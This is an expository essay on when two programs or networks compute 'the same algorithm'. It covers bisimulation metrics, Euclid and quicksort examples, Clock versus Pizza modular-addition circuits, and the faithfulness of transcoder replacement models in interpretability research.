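With ε = 0, this is ordinary probabilistic bisimulation. With ε above 0, the relation is no longer transitive, as an example from Spork and colleagues shows. Eleven states, s0 to s10, have the same label. Each moves to either "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" rises in steps of 0.1, from 0 for s0 to 1 for s10. Each state is within 0.1 of the next, yet s0 always moves to "no" and s10 always moves to "yes".

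Tolerances add up instead. If s is within ε1 of t, and t is within ε2 of u, then s is within ε1 + ε2 of u. For interpretations, Sun and Toneva prove that if one is within η of a circuit's output and a second is within η of the first, the second is within 2η of the circuit's output.

We could require transitivity, but we would then have to cut the chain from s0 to s10 somewhere, and no place is better than another. Prabhakar's approximate merging of neurons has the same problem. Spork and colleagues found that deciding whether two states are equivalent under such a relation is NP-complete, so no fast general method is likely to exist. They also found that the relation can accept one model as a match and reject another that is exactly bisimilar to the first.

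Small tolerances also add up over time. For ε-bisimilar states, the probability of any event in the next k steps can differ by up to 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and some systems reach this limit. Suppose that, for any set of tokens, two language models' probabilities that the next token is in the set never differ by more than 0.01. Over 100 tokens, the probability that the text has some property, such as containing a particular word, could differ by up to 0.63. With a tolerance of 0.001, the limit is about 0.10. Over an unlimited number of steps, one state may be certain to reach a goal that an ε-bisimilar state never reaches, however small ε is.

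### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric replaces the fixed tolerance with a distance between 0 and 1. According to *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024), Josée Desharnais and colleagues introduced such metrics in 1999, and two systems are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. For labelled Markov chains, one common version follows two rules:

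- If s and t have different labels, d(s, t) = 1.
- If they have the same label, d(s, t) = c × W, where W is the distance between their next states.

W is the smallest average distance between matched states, over all ways of matching the probabilities of s's next states with those of t's. The discount c, a number below 1 as in *A behavioural pseudometric for continuous-time Markov processes* (2025), makes later differences count for less. The second rule defines distances in terms of other distances, so one starts with 0 for every pair and applies both rules repeatedly. *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics* (2016) describes these step-limited distances, which converge to the full metric as the number of steps grows.

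*Fixed-point Characterization of Compositionality Properties of Probabilistic Processes Combinators* (2014) applies a similar idea to systems that can choose between steps. For every step one system can take, the other must have a step with the same label that leaves the two no further apart than before. Ordinary bisimulation is the case where the distance stays at 0.

With c = 0.9, neighbouring states in the chain are 0.09 apart, and s0 and s10 are 0.9 apart. The distances obey the triangle inequality, d(s, u) ≤ d(s, t) + d(t, u), which takes the place of transitivity. This is why "at distance 0" is an equivalence relation but "at most 0.1 apart" is not, since 0 + 0 = 0 but 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

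The parity programs show what such a metric adds. Suppose each program draws one of the eight inputs at random, then shows the input, the middle value and the output. The distance between two programs is then 0.81 times the share of inputs on which their middle values differ:

| Pair | Inputs with different middle values | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 of 8 | 0.20 |
| A and B | 4 of 8 | 0.41 |
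| B and C | 5 of 8 | 0.51 |
| D and any other | 8 of 8 | 0.81 |

If we count programs as the same when they are at most 0.45 apart, A is the same as both B and C, but B and C differ from each other. As with exact bisimulation, the result depends on the observables, and all the distances fall to 0 if we hide the middle value.

This metric measures how soon and how often a difference appears, but not how large it is. A middle value of 2 is as far from 0 as a middle value of 1. Networks have real-valued activations, so a metric for them would also need a distance between labels. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) joins a large network and its compressed version into one network and bounds how far their outputs can differ over a set of inputs. Despite the paper's title, this is only input-output equivalence within a tolerance.

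## Whether one relation can capture "the same algorithm"

Every test so far has depended on a choice of observables, allowed maps or tolerances. If one choice is correct, meaning that it relates two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm, then we can define an algorithm as the equivalence class of all programs that express it.

### Algorithms as classes of programs

Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, trace this view to Robin Milner. Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, defined when one program simulates another and treated two programs as equivalent if each simulates the other. Equivalent programs can differ in details such as how they control the order of their steps and how they present their data. Milner described the resulting equivalence classes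 as "approximations to the algorithms" that their members express.

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, constructs such classes and compares them to Gottlob Frege's definition of the number 42 as the class of all sets with 42 members. We can write an algorithm only by writing one of its programs, just as we can write a rational number only as a particular fraction, such as 3/5 or 6/10.

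Yanofsky's programs are descriptions of primitive recursive functions, which one builds from very simple functions by feeding one into another, running several side by side, and looping. Some computable functions cannot be built this way. Yanofsky then lists changes that leave the algorithm the same:

- A program may do two unrelated tasks in either order.
- It may run a loop n times, or run it n − 1 times and do the last round separately.
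- It may do two unrelated tasks in one loop or give each its own loop.

The full list also makes composition associative, so composing f with g and then with h gives the same algorithm as composing f with the composite of g and h. This rule alone does not equate the parity programs A and B, because regrouping their bits relies on a fact about XOR.

The strictest relation would treat every program as its own algorithm, and the loosest would treat any two programs with equal outputs as the same algorithm. Yanofsky chooses a relation in between, but calls the choice subjective and expects others to add or remove rules for other purposes.

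### Three versions of Euclid's algorithm

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for one. Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version replaces the larger number by its remainder after division by the smaller. Euclid himself repeatedly subtracted the smaller from the larger. A third version replaces the larger number by its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller. On 11 and 4, they run as follows:

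| Version | Pairs of numbers |
|---|---|
| Division | 11, 4 → 4, 3 → 3, 1 → output 1 |
| Subtraction | 11, 4 → 7, 4 → 3, 4 → 3, 1 → 2, 1 → 1, 1 → output 1 |
| Nearest multiple | 11, 4 → 4, 1 → output 1 |

People call all three versions "the Euclidean algorithm". But a child who cannot divide can still use the subtraction version, which is slower than the division version. In this example, the division and nearest-multiple versions have no intermediate pair in common.

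This example allows several consistent equivalence relations, so it shows only that someone has to choose between them. If we count every step, all three versions differ. If we hide the individual subtractions and ignore the order within a pair, the first two match, because each division corresponds to a run of subtractions. To include the third, we need a description as loose as "keep replacing the pair by a smaller pair with the same greatest common divisor".

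The programming language can determine this choice without anyone noticing. On a Turing machine that writes the number 4 as four strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the first two versions can become the same program. Blass and colleagues therefore insist on a language in which a program can treat division as a single step.

### Disagreement and purpose

Blass and colleagues also point out that competent people disagree about such cases. The inventor of an algorithm is more likely than someone who later modifies it to call the two versions the same. Bergstra and Middelburg consider this a weak argument, since people are bound to disagree until somebody gives a precise definition. They are right that people can propose a relation despite the disagreement, but no single relation can match the judgements of two people who disagree, so adopting one would require somebody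 to change what they call the same algorithm.

A person's judgement can also change with the purpose. Suppose program Q turns a text x into a text g(x), program P turns that into f(g(x)), and each runs in linear time and needs very little memory. We can combine them in two ways:

- Run Q once, store g(x) and run P on it. This takes linear time, but the stored text can take up a lot of memory.
- Run P without storing g(x). Whenever P needs a character, run Q again to find it. This uses little memory but generally takes quadratic time.

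An engineer with a small device would count these as different algorithms, while someone with ample time and memory may regard the difference as an implementation detail. No single relation can serve both users, because it must either include the pair or leave it out. This leaves open whether each purpose could have its own relation.

### Chains of small changes

The last argument of Blass and colleagues applies even to one person with one purpose. Quicksort picks an element of a list, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones and sorts each part in the same way. Programmers often leave parts with M or fewer elements unsorted, then finish with insertion sort, which moves elements into place one at a time. Changing M from 10 to 11 seems minor, but on a list of 1,000 elements, M = 1 gives ordinary quicksort and M = 1,000 gives insertion sort alone.

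The chain works only for a fixed list length. If the program must sort lists of any length, no finite M turns quicksort into insertion sort. Blass and colleagues make a similar point about a chain that starts from mergesort. Another of their chains avoids this problem. It starts with a program that works down a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions and asks only the six on its path. We can change the program so that it always asks the first k questions and then only those it still needs. With k = 1 it is the original program, and with k = 63 it asks all 63 questions before deciding.

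These three claims cannot all be true: neighbours in the chain express the same algorithm, the two ends do not, and expressing the same algorithm is a transitive relation. Every equivalence relation is transitive, so none can satisfy the first two claims. The same problem arose with the eleven states whose probabilities rose in steps of 0.1.

This is the only one of the four arguments that still holds once the purpose is settled. It refutes every equivalence relation that respects our intuitive judgements about both neighbouring programs and the two ends of the chain, but not a relation that overrules some of those judgements. One such relation lets the observer see which queries the program makes. The programs with k = 10 and k = 11 then already differ on some inputs, so the chain breaks at its first links. But this relation also separates programs that most people would call the same.

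### A relation for programs on bits

Bergstra and Middelburg accept that cost in a restricted setting. Their programs turn a fixed number of input bits into a fixed number of output bits. A program can read and set single bits, jump forward and stop, and it may keep intermediate results in auxiliary registers, each of which holds one bit. The relation is the smallest equivalence relation that allows four kinds of change:

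1. replacing a program by one with the same behaviour, meaning that it performs the same reads and writes and continues in the same way after each possible reply;
2. exchanging 0 and 1 throughout in an auxiliary register;
3. renumbering the auxiliary registers;
4. swapping two instructions that always follow one another, if their order makes no difference.

They prove that programs related in this way compute the same function in the same number of steps, provided that the auxiliary registers start with suitable contents. The converse is false. For instance, a useless read of the first input takes as long as a useless read of the second, but none of the four changes turns one into the other. (Their own counterexample fails. It consists of two programs that differ only in writing a useless 0 or a useless 1 to an auxiliary register, and the second kind of change relates them.)

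Whether the two parity programs express the same algorithm depends on how they keep track of the bits they have read. Suppose A and B each store their middle value in a register. The two values are equal on the input 000 and opposite on 110, so the programs stay different even if we renumber registers or exchange 0 and 1. Suppose instead that A and B keep track of the bits by jumping to different places in their code. Each program then reads three bits in some order and writes the answer. Swapping the reads turns one program into the other, so they express the same algorithm.

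Bergstra and Middelburg also define a coarser relation, which compares only what programs do on actual inputs, but they reject it as too coarse. For example, suppose one program outputs 1 when its input makes a certain logical formula true and 0 otherwise, and a second program is the same except that it outputs 0 in both cases. If no input makes the formula true, the two programs always do the same thing, but only the first is testing the formula. Bergstra and Middelburg conclude that any relation closer than their first to the ordinary notion of the same algorithm must be finer than this second relation.

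Their hypothesis is weaker than Milner's. They expect a family of relations that capture the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm" to different degrees, much like van Glabbeek's catalogue of relations for processes. They do not discuss the chains in their reply to Blass and colleagues, but their relation fails at any link where the number of steps changes. It also distinguishes a program from a copy with one useless instruction removed, and they are unsure whether those two should count as the same algorithm.

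### A metric in place of a relation

Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance. The definition uses computable transformations that turn every program into a program for the same function. Adding a comment is one example. Let K(s) be the length of the shortest program for a transformation s. Then

d(i, j) = the smallest value of max(K(s₁), …, K(sₙ)) over all chains of transformations that lead from program i to program j

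The length of the chain does not matter, only its most complicated step.

Doubrovinski proves that, for any computable function, there is no upper limit to the distances between its programs. Simple steps can't connect every pair, because a transformation must preserve the function of every program it is applied to. For example, we could try to turn program i into program j by copying j into i as a comment, one character at a time, and then applying a switch that makes the comment the active code. But that switch would change the function of any program whose comment computes something else. No algorithm can always tell whether two pieces of code compute the same function, so a safe switch needs built-in information about particular programs, which makes it longer.

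The distance satisfies a stronger condition than the triangle inequality:

d(i, k) ≤ max(d(i, j), d(j, k))

If two distances are at most 5, the third is too. "At most r apart" is therefore transitive for every r, whereas "at most 0.1 apart" is not transitive under bisimulation metrics. The proof of symmetry allows a small constant error, so we require both d(i, j) and d(j, i) to be at most r. This gives an exact equivalence relation for each r, and these relations become coarser as r grows.

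Chains of small changes no longer produce a contradiction, because the metric does not place the ends of the chain far apart. A short transformation can recognise the quicksort program above and raise M by 1. Repeating it any number of times does not add to the distance, so the programs with M = 1 and M = 1,000 are close.

This also makes the metric of little use for comparing short programs. Doubrovinski notes that d(i, j) is at most about K(i) + K(j), since a transformation can contain both programs and replace one by the other. A fast method for finding the shortest network of roads between towns and a brute-force search for it both have short programs, so the distance between them must be small. Yet Doubrovinski uses a pair like this to show that equal outputs are too coarse a standard. The distances also depend, up to a constant, on the choice of programming language, and for the parity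 programs that constant could outweigh everything else.

The distance is also uncomputable. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can estimate it to within a fixed factor, even with a device that solves the halting problem. In its favour, the metric respects composition, so replacing a subroutine moves the whole program by at most the distance between the old and new subroutines, plus a constant. Doubrovinski leaves open whether it is the only metric with suitable properties.

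### Clock and Pizza in formulas

The same questions arise for trained networks, and addition modulo 59 is the best-studied case. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. A network uses several values of k, called frequencies, each with its own circle.

The Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates to add the two angles:

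cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then compares the result with each candidate answer c:

Clock score for c = cos w(a + b − c)

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint gives only half the required angle, and it falls on the opposite side of the centre when the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because half a turn becomes a full turn. A ReLU layer can do this approximately, since it can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The result is

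Pizza score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

With k = 1, the Clock gives the correct answer, 30, a score of 1 for both 15 + 15 and 30 + 0. The Pizza also gives it a score of 1 for 15 + 15, but only 0.03 for 30 + 0, because 30 and 0 lie almost opposite each other on the circle. A Pizza network makes up for this with its other circles.

### Measurements on two networks

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which weights both inputs equally whatever they are. Besides the measure of distance dependence described in the opening section, they used three tests:

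- They measured how the score responds to small changes in each input's point. The Pizza formula uses only the sum of the two points, so it responds to both in the same way, whereas the Clock formula generally does not. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the constant-attention network scored 99% and the other 33%.
- They cut the constant-attention network down to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.
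- With one circle, this network was right on 33% of sums and failed completely at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles, it reached 91%. The ordinary-attention network reached 100% with three.

These are strong reasons to think that the two networks produce their scores differently, but they give less evidence about the steps in between. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP layer's outputs for all inputs to check that it doubles the angle, but didn't explain how it does so.

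Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks that mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions, which gives a chain like those of Blass and colleagues. The measures changed sharply at one proportion, so this chain has a more natural place to cut than the one from quicksort to insertion sort. But that proportion depended on the network's width, and some networks near it may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many networks belonged to neither group, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict standard for arranging numbers in circles.

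### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same template, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10, because it is the only number in this range that belongs to both 3, 10, 17 and so on, and 10, 23, 36 and so on.

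The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues replace the exact lists with approximate ones. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of numbers that lie near one another on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other groups that also contain the answer, so the answer gets the highest total score. The template needs only about log n frequencies for addition modulo n, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew at that rate. Under most training conditions, accuracy did not fall when the researchers replaced each first-layer neuron with a simple wave fitted to it.

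They compare the template to breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level and is the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue. They also say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the features the template uses. They use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole neural network, whereas earlier researchers had used it to mean the circuit that handles a single frequency.

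Any two networks with equal outputs share some abstraction (Sun and Toneva, Theorem E.1), so a shared template is informative only if it excludes something. This template excludes lookup tables and networks that use all 29 possible frequencies, as some simple networks do. But it still permits many different circuits because, as McCracken and colleagues note, any neuron that follows a wave will be active on such groups.

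### The same disc before the non-linear step

The later paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues makes a stronger claim, about the circuits themselves. They assume that a first-layer neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

before the non-linear function, where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If the shifts are equal, this can be rewritten as

cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. This explains the disc found in both networks that Zhong and colleagues compared. If the two shifts vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. In either case, the neuron does not receive the product that the Clock needs. A network without attention that receives its two inputs side by side had the torus, so the measurement can detect a difference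 between networks.

This is good evidence against the Clock as an account of what enters the MLP layer. It does not explain why the two released networks differ so much in their scores and gradients, because the disc does not determine what later weights do with it. The comparisons come out as follows:

| What the comparison looks at | Constant and ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| The chosen answer | same |
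| The template for the whole network | same |
| The main shape of one frequency group before the non-linear step | same |
| How far the correct score depends on the distance between the inputs | different |
| Whether the score responds equally to both inputs | different |

These rows are not ordered from coarse to fine. The networks look alike in the middle but different at the end, and if we count the scores as outputs, they are not even input-output equivalent.

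In the idealised algorithms with a single circle, no two numbers are exactly opposite because 59 is odd, so the Pizza's midpoint determines the Clock's summed angle. The summed angle does not determine the midpoint, since 15 + 15 and 30 + 0 have the same sum but different midpoints. The Clock is therefore a constructive abstraction of the Pizza, as program A is of program C, if the output is only the chosen answer. This fails if the output includes the scores, because the Pizza's scores also depend on the distance. With several circles, even the chosen answers can differ when we patch one circle at a time, because the Pizza gives some circles more weight than others.

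Later papers have not settled on one usage. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer for this task as using the Clock. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, presents Clock and Pizza as two solutions and also reports the unified account. Nguyen studies modular multiplication, where earlier researchers had found that networks use all frequencies instead of a few. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Nguyen attributes the apparent difference between multiplication and addition to the choice of coordinates, not to the algorithm.

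## What a replacement model must share with the network it stands for

Researchers build a replacement model because the original network is hard to read. They study the replacement and draw conclusions about the original. The two models always differ somewhere, and which differences matter depends on those conclusions.

### Transcoders

The neurons in an MLP layer are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer that researchers train to reproduce the MLP layer's outputs from its inputs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and researchers have since trained them for much larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the computation in two steps, which in slightly simpler notation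 are

z = f(Eh + b)

ŷ = Dz + b′

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP layer, and ŷ approximates the vector that leaves it. The list z is much longer than h, but nearly all its entries are 0 on any one token. Each entry of z is called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features also write to later layers. Let xₖ be the residual stream at layer k and yₖ the output of the original MLP there. Then

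aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises

Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

The first sum is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second runs over all features, and dᵢ contains feature i's output weights across all the layers it writes to. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second sum roughly equals the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each. For a model with 18 layers, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

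This training resembles a trace test with a tolerance. The observer sees the output of every MLP layer on the training texts, but not how the layer computes it. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that comparing so many steps limits how far the mechanisms can diverge. Two sorting algorithms whose memory matches after every step are probably the same algorithm. But each layer of the replacement can still compute its output in a different way.

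### Full and local replacement models

In a full replacement model, the transcoder replaces every MLP layer, and attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest one for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in about 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One reason for the mismatch is that errors accumulate. Each layer of the transcoder was trained on the original's activations, but in the full replacement model it receives activations that earlier layers have distorted.

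To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model, which has no such gap. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who apply the method to image generators, list three substitutions:

1. Where the network rescales a vector by dividing it by a measure of its size, use the divisor from the original run.
2. Use the attention pattern from the original run, which fixes how much each token's vector draws on every other.
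3. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder plus a fixed error term, which is the difference between their outputs on the original run.

With these quantities fixed, the active features affect one another only through additions and multiplications by constants. One can therefore draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

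A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s → t) adds up all the direct paths from s to t. The incoming edges add up to the target's value before JumpReLU, apart from any constant terms. For example, a feature with activation 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1, and one with activation 3 and weight −0.2 contributes −0.6. If an error term adds 0.1, the total is 0.5.

A complete graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. They also group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path works out the last digit, others estimate the size of the sum, and the paths join to give 95.

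Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph cannot explain why the network attended where it did. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It omits the more interesting step, where the network finds that word because "Aunt" came before it.

### An exact match by construction

On its own prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. This would be true of any transcoder, however bad. Let T be the transcoder and x₀ the vector that enters the MLP layer on this prompt. The error term is

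e = MLP(x₀) − T(x₀)

so T(x₀) + e = MLP(x₀), whatever T computes.

Parity program A shows how little this establishes. Suppose we replace its first step, m = x1 XOR x2, with a step that always returns 1. On the input 110, m should be 0, so the error term is −1. Adding it makes the step return 0, and the program gives the right output. If we keep that error term and change the input to 010, m and the output should both be 1, but the corrected step still returns 0, so the program outputs 0.

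Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact match does not guarantee a shared mechanism. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and worse further away. The error term guarantees less than a first-order Taylor approximation does, because it makes the two values equal at one point without affecting how the transcoder responds to changes in the input.

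### Perturbation tests

The two models can therefore differ as soon as someone changes an activation, and Ameisen and colleagues measured by how much. In one test, they switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the effect on later features in the original model. The influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically.

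Another test made the same change in the original and in the local replacement model and compared the effects at later layers. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. As the discrepancies compounded over further layers, the predicted direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, and its predicted size could be badly wrong. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often, but they did slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and clearly worse at predicting their size.

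Their experiments on particular prompts gave more encouraging results. In the addition example, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and Claude answered 98, which keeps the original tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for 9, Claude answered 91, though by the same reasoning the answer should have ended in 2, from 6 + 6. They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its usual value to change the output, and they suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

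These experiments are a weak test of individual edges in the graph. If A has an edge to B, suppressing A will almost always lower B, because the experiment adds the same vector and keeps the same attention pattern that the researchers used to calculate the edge. The experiments are more informative about whether the change then spreads from B to C and on to the output, as the graph predicts.

Hanna and Ameisen tested such indirect effects in Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should output "an", because "accountant" comes after it. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Multiplying random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when they held all other features fixed, so that the "accountant" features could act only directly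 on the output. The "accountant" features therefore seem to act partly through other features, as they do in the graph.

### Right outputs by another route

Olah constructed a case in which the original mechanism is known and a transcoder departs from it. The original takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, most numbers are 0 and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data finds the same two features per number. Olah then replaced about 5% of the data with copies of a single input p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

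p × ReLU(λ(x1 + x2 + x3) − b)

On the input p, this one feature can produce all three 1s, while the original mechanism needs three active neurons. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, and because p is so common, this reduction outweighs the drawback of learning a special case. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they stayed off on p. The original has no special mechanism for p, so the transcoder gets the right answer with a different mechanism.

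For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the special feature returns 1 on p, and the first three outputs are correctly 1, 1, 1. When the first input drops to 0.9, the original returns 0.9, 1, 1. If the ordinary features stay off, the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, because its three outputs all depend on the same sum.

The Jacobian, which is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input, reveals this difference even at p itself:

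| | Slope with respect to x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 in the original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y1 in the transcoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing them in full would take too much compute for a large model, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the right penalty on average. With the penalty, the special feature disappeared, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly off. Olah presents the work as preliminary and describes how training could get around the penalty by giving a feature large weights and a very negative bias, so that it supplies the required slope while barely being active.

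*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model that computes a logical formula, that cross-layer transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The penalty in the training loss helps explain why. Suppose a feature writes to one layer with output weights of length 1, and c times its activation is 1. Its penalty is λ tanh(1), or 0.76λ. If it also writes to a later layer with weights of length 1, the combined length is √2 and the penalty rises to 0.89λ. Using a second such feature at the later layer instead would bring the total to 1.52λ.

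This is like a replacement for program A that still displays m but looks up the final answer in a table. Flipping m changes A's output but would not change the replacement's. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. In one of their graphs, the cross-layer transcoder reduced a path through seven features for "Copenhagen" to features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid how the features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other.

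### What matching slopes guarantees

Suppose an MLP layer f and a transcoder g have the same value and the same Jacobian J at x₀. By the definition of a derivative, a change δ in the input gives

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + r(δ)

g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + Jδ + s(δ)

where r(δ) and s(δ) shrink faster than δ does. Subtracting one line from the other leaves r(δ) − s(δ). For small enough changes, the gap between the two outputs is therefore negligible compared with the change itself. If f and g are made of ReLU units, the gap is exactly 0 until the change switches one of the units on or off.

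Nothing follows about larger changes. Take f(x) = x and

g(x) = x + K × ReLU(x − 3)

Both functions have value 1 and slope 1 at x = 1, and they agree for all x below 3. At x = 5 they differ by 2K, where K can be any number.

Matching every value and slope of a layer also doesn't guarantee that the replacement will respond the same way to changes inside the layer. Merging two neurons, as in Prabhakar's method, can preserve all the values and slopes but change the effect of switching a neuron off.

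Matching slopes helps because training uses a limited number of inputs. If f and g agreed on every input in some open region, their slopes would automatically agree there, and matching them would add nothing. In Olah's example, the two mechanisms had the same values at p but different slopes.

In a local replacement model, the error terms already make the values match at every layer. If each layer's Jacobian matched too, then by the chain rule the whole model's Jacobian would match. The replacement model would then correctly predict the effect of any sufficiently small change to the residual stream, as long as the attention pattern and the divisors stayed fixed in both models. This guarantee would not cover larger changes, such as flipping the sign of a feature or multiplying it by five.

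Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 publicly available transcoders and found that the match between Jacobians depends mainly on one kind of feature. These "neuron features" have input and output weights that closely follow those of a single neuron in the original layer. In late layers they make up more than half of all feature activations. The other features match the Jacobian poorly and vary from one training run to the next. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a transcoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 9% of the others. With a million features, the figures were about 91% and 1%. Two transcoders can therefore lead to quite different explanations of the same layer.

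### Fidelity figures from 2026

Several papers from 2026 report how often a replacement model and its original agree on the most likely next token. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) is about a model fine-tuned to reason at length. The paper's adapters are sparse layers meant to capture what fine-tuning changed in the MLP layers. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues used transcoders for four Qwen-3 models to study how AI agents store and retrieve facts.

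| Replacement | Tested on | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model (2025) | Tokens the original predicts correctly with under 80% confidence | about 50% |
| Adapters for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters | 5 million tokens of the model's own text | 86.4% to 90.8% |
| Transcoders for Qwen-3 models | Prompts in a fixed format about an agent's memory | 97.3% to 98.7% |

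The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows do not show steady progress. On the reasoning model's text, even the model from before fine-tuning had the same most likely token 60.8% of the time. The prompts in the last row follow three templates, and the test covered only one token in each. Mao and colleagues don't specify in their description of the test whether the replacement included error terms, which matters because a local replacement model with error terms should score 100%, apart from rounding.

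The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking of two replacements. Shabalin and Piotrowski made a simpler replacement by keeping only the most active neurons of an MLP layer, setting the others to 0 and training one linear map to correct the result. A model with this replacement gave next-token probabilities closer to the original's than a model with transcoders did, but the replacement was worse at reproducing the layer's output. A transcoder may therefore use part of its capacity on details that hardly affect the model's predictions.

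### A separate warrant

Natural language autoencoders put a network's activations into English. One model turns an activation into a short description, and a second tries to recover the activation from the description alone. In the versions for Claude models, the recovered activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a general point about substitutes by arguing that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

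They see the same gap in replacement models. An explanation drawn from a transcoder describes the transcoder, and it holds for the original network only if the two work alike, which requires separate evidence. They say that researchers count a transcoder as faithful when its outputs match the original's. This understates the evidence somewhat, since training also compares every layer. But comparisons on ordinary runs can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same results at every point compared. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

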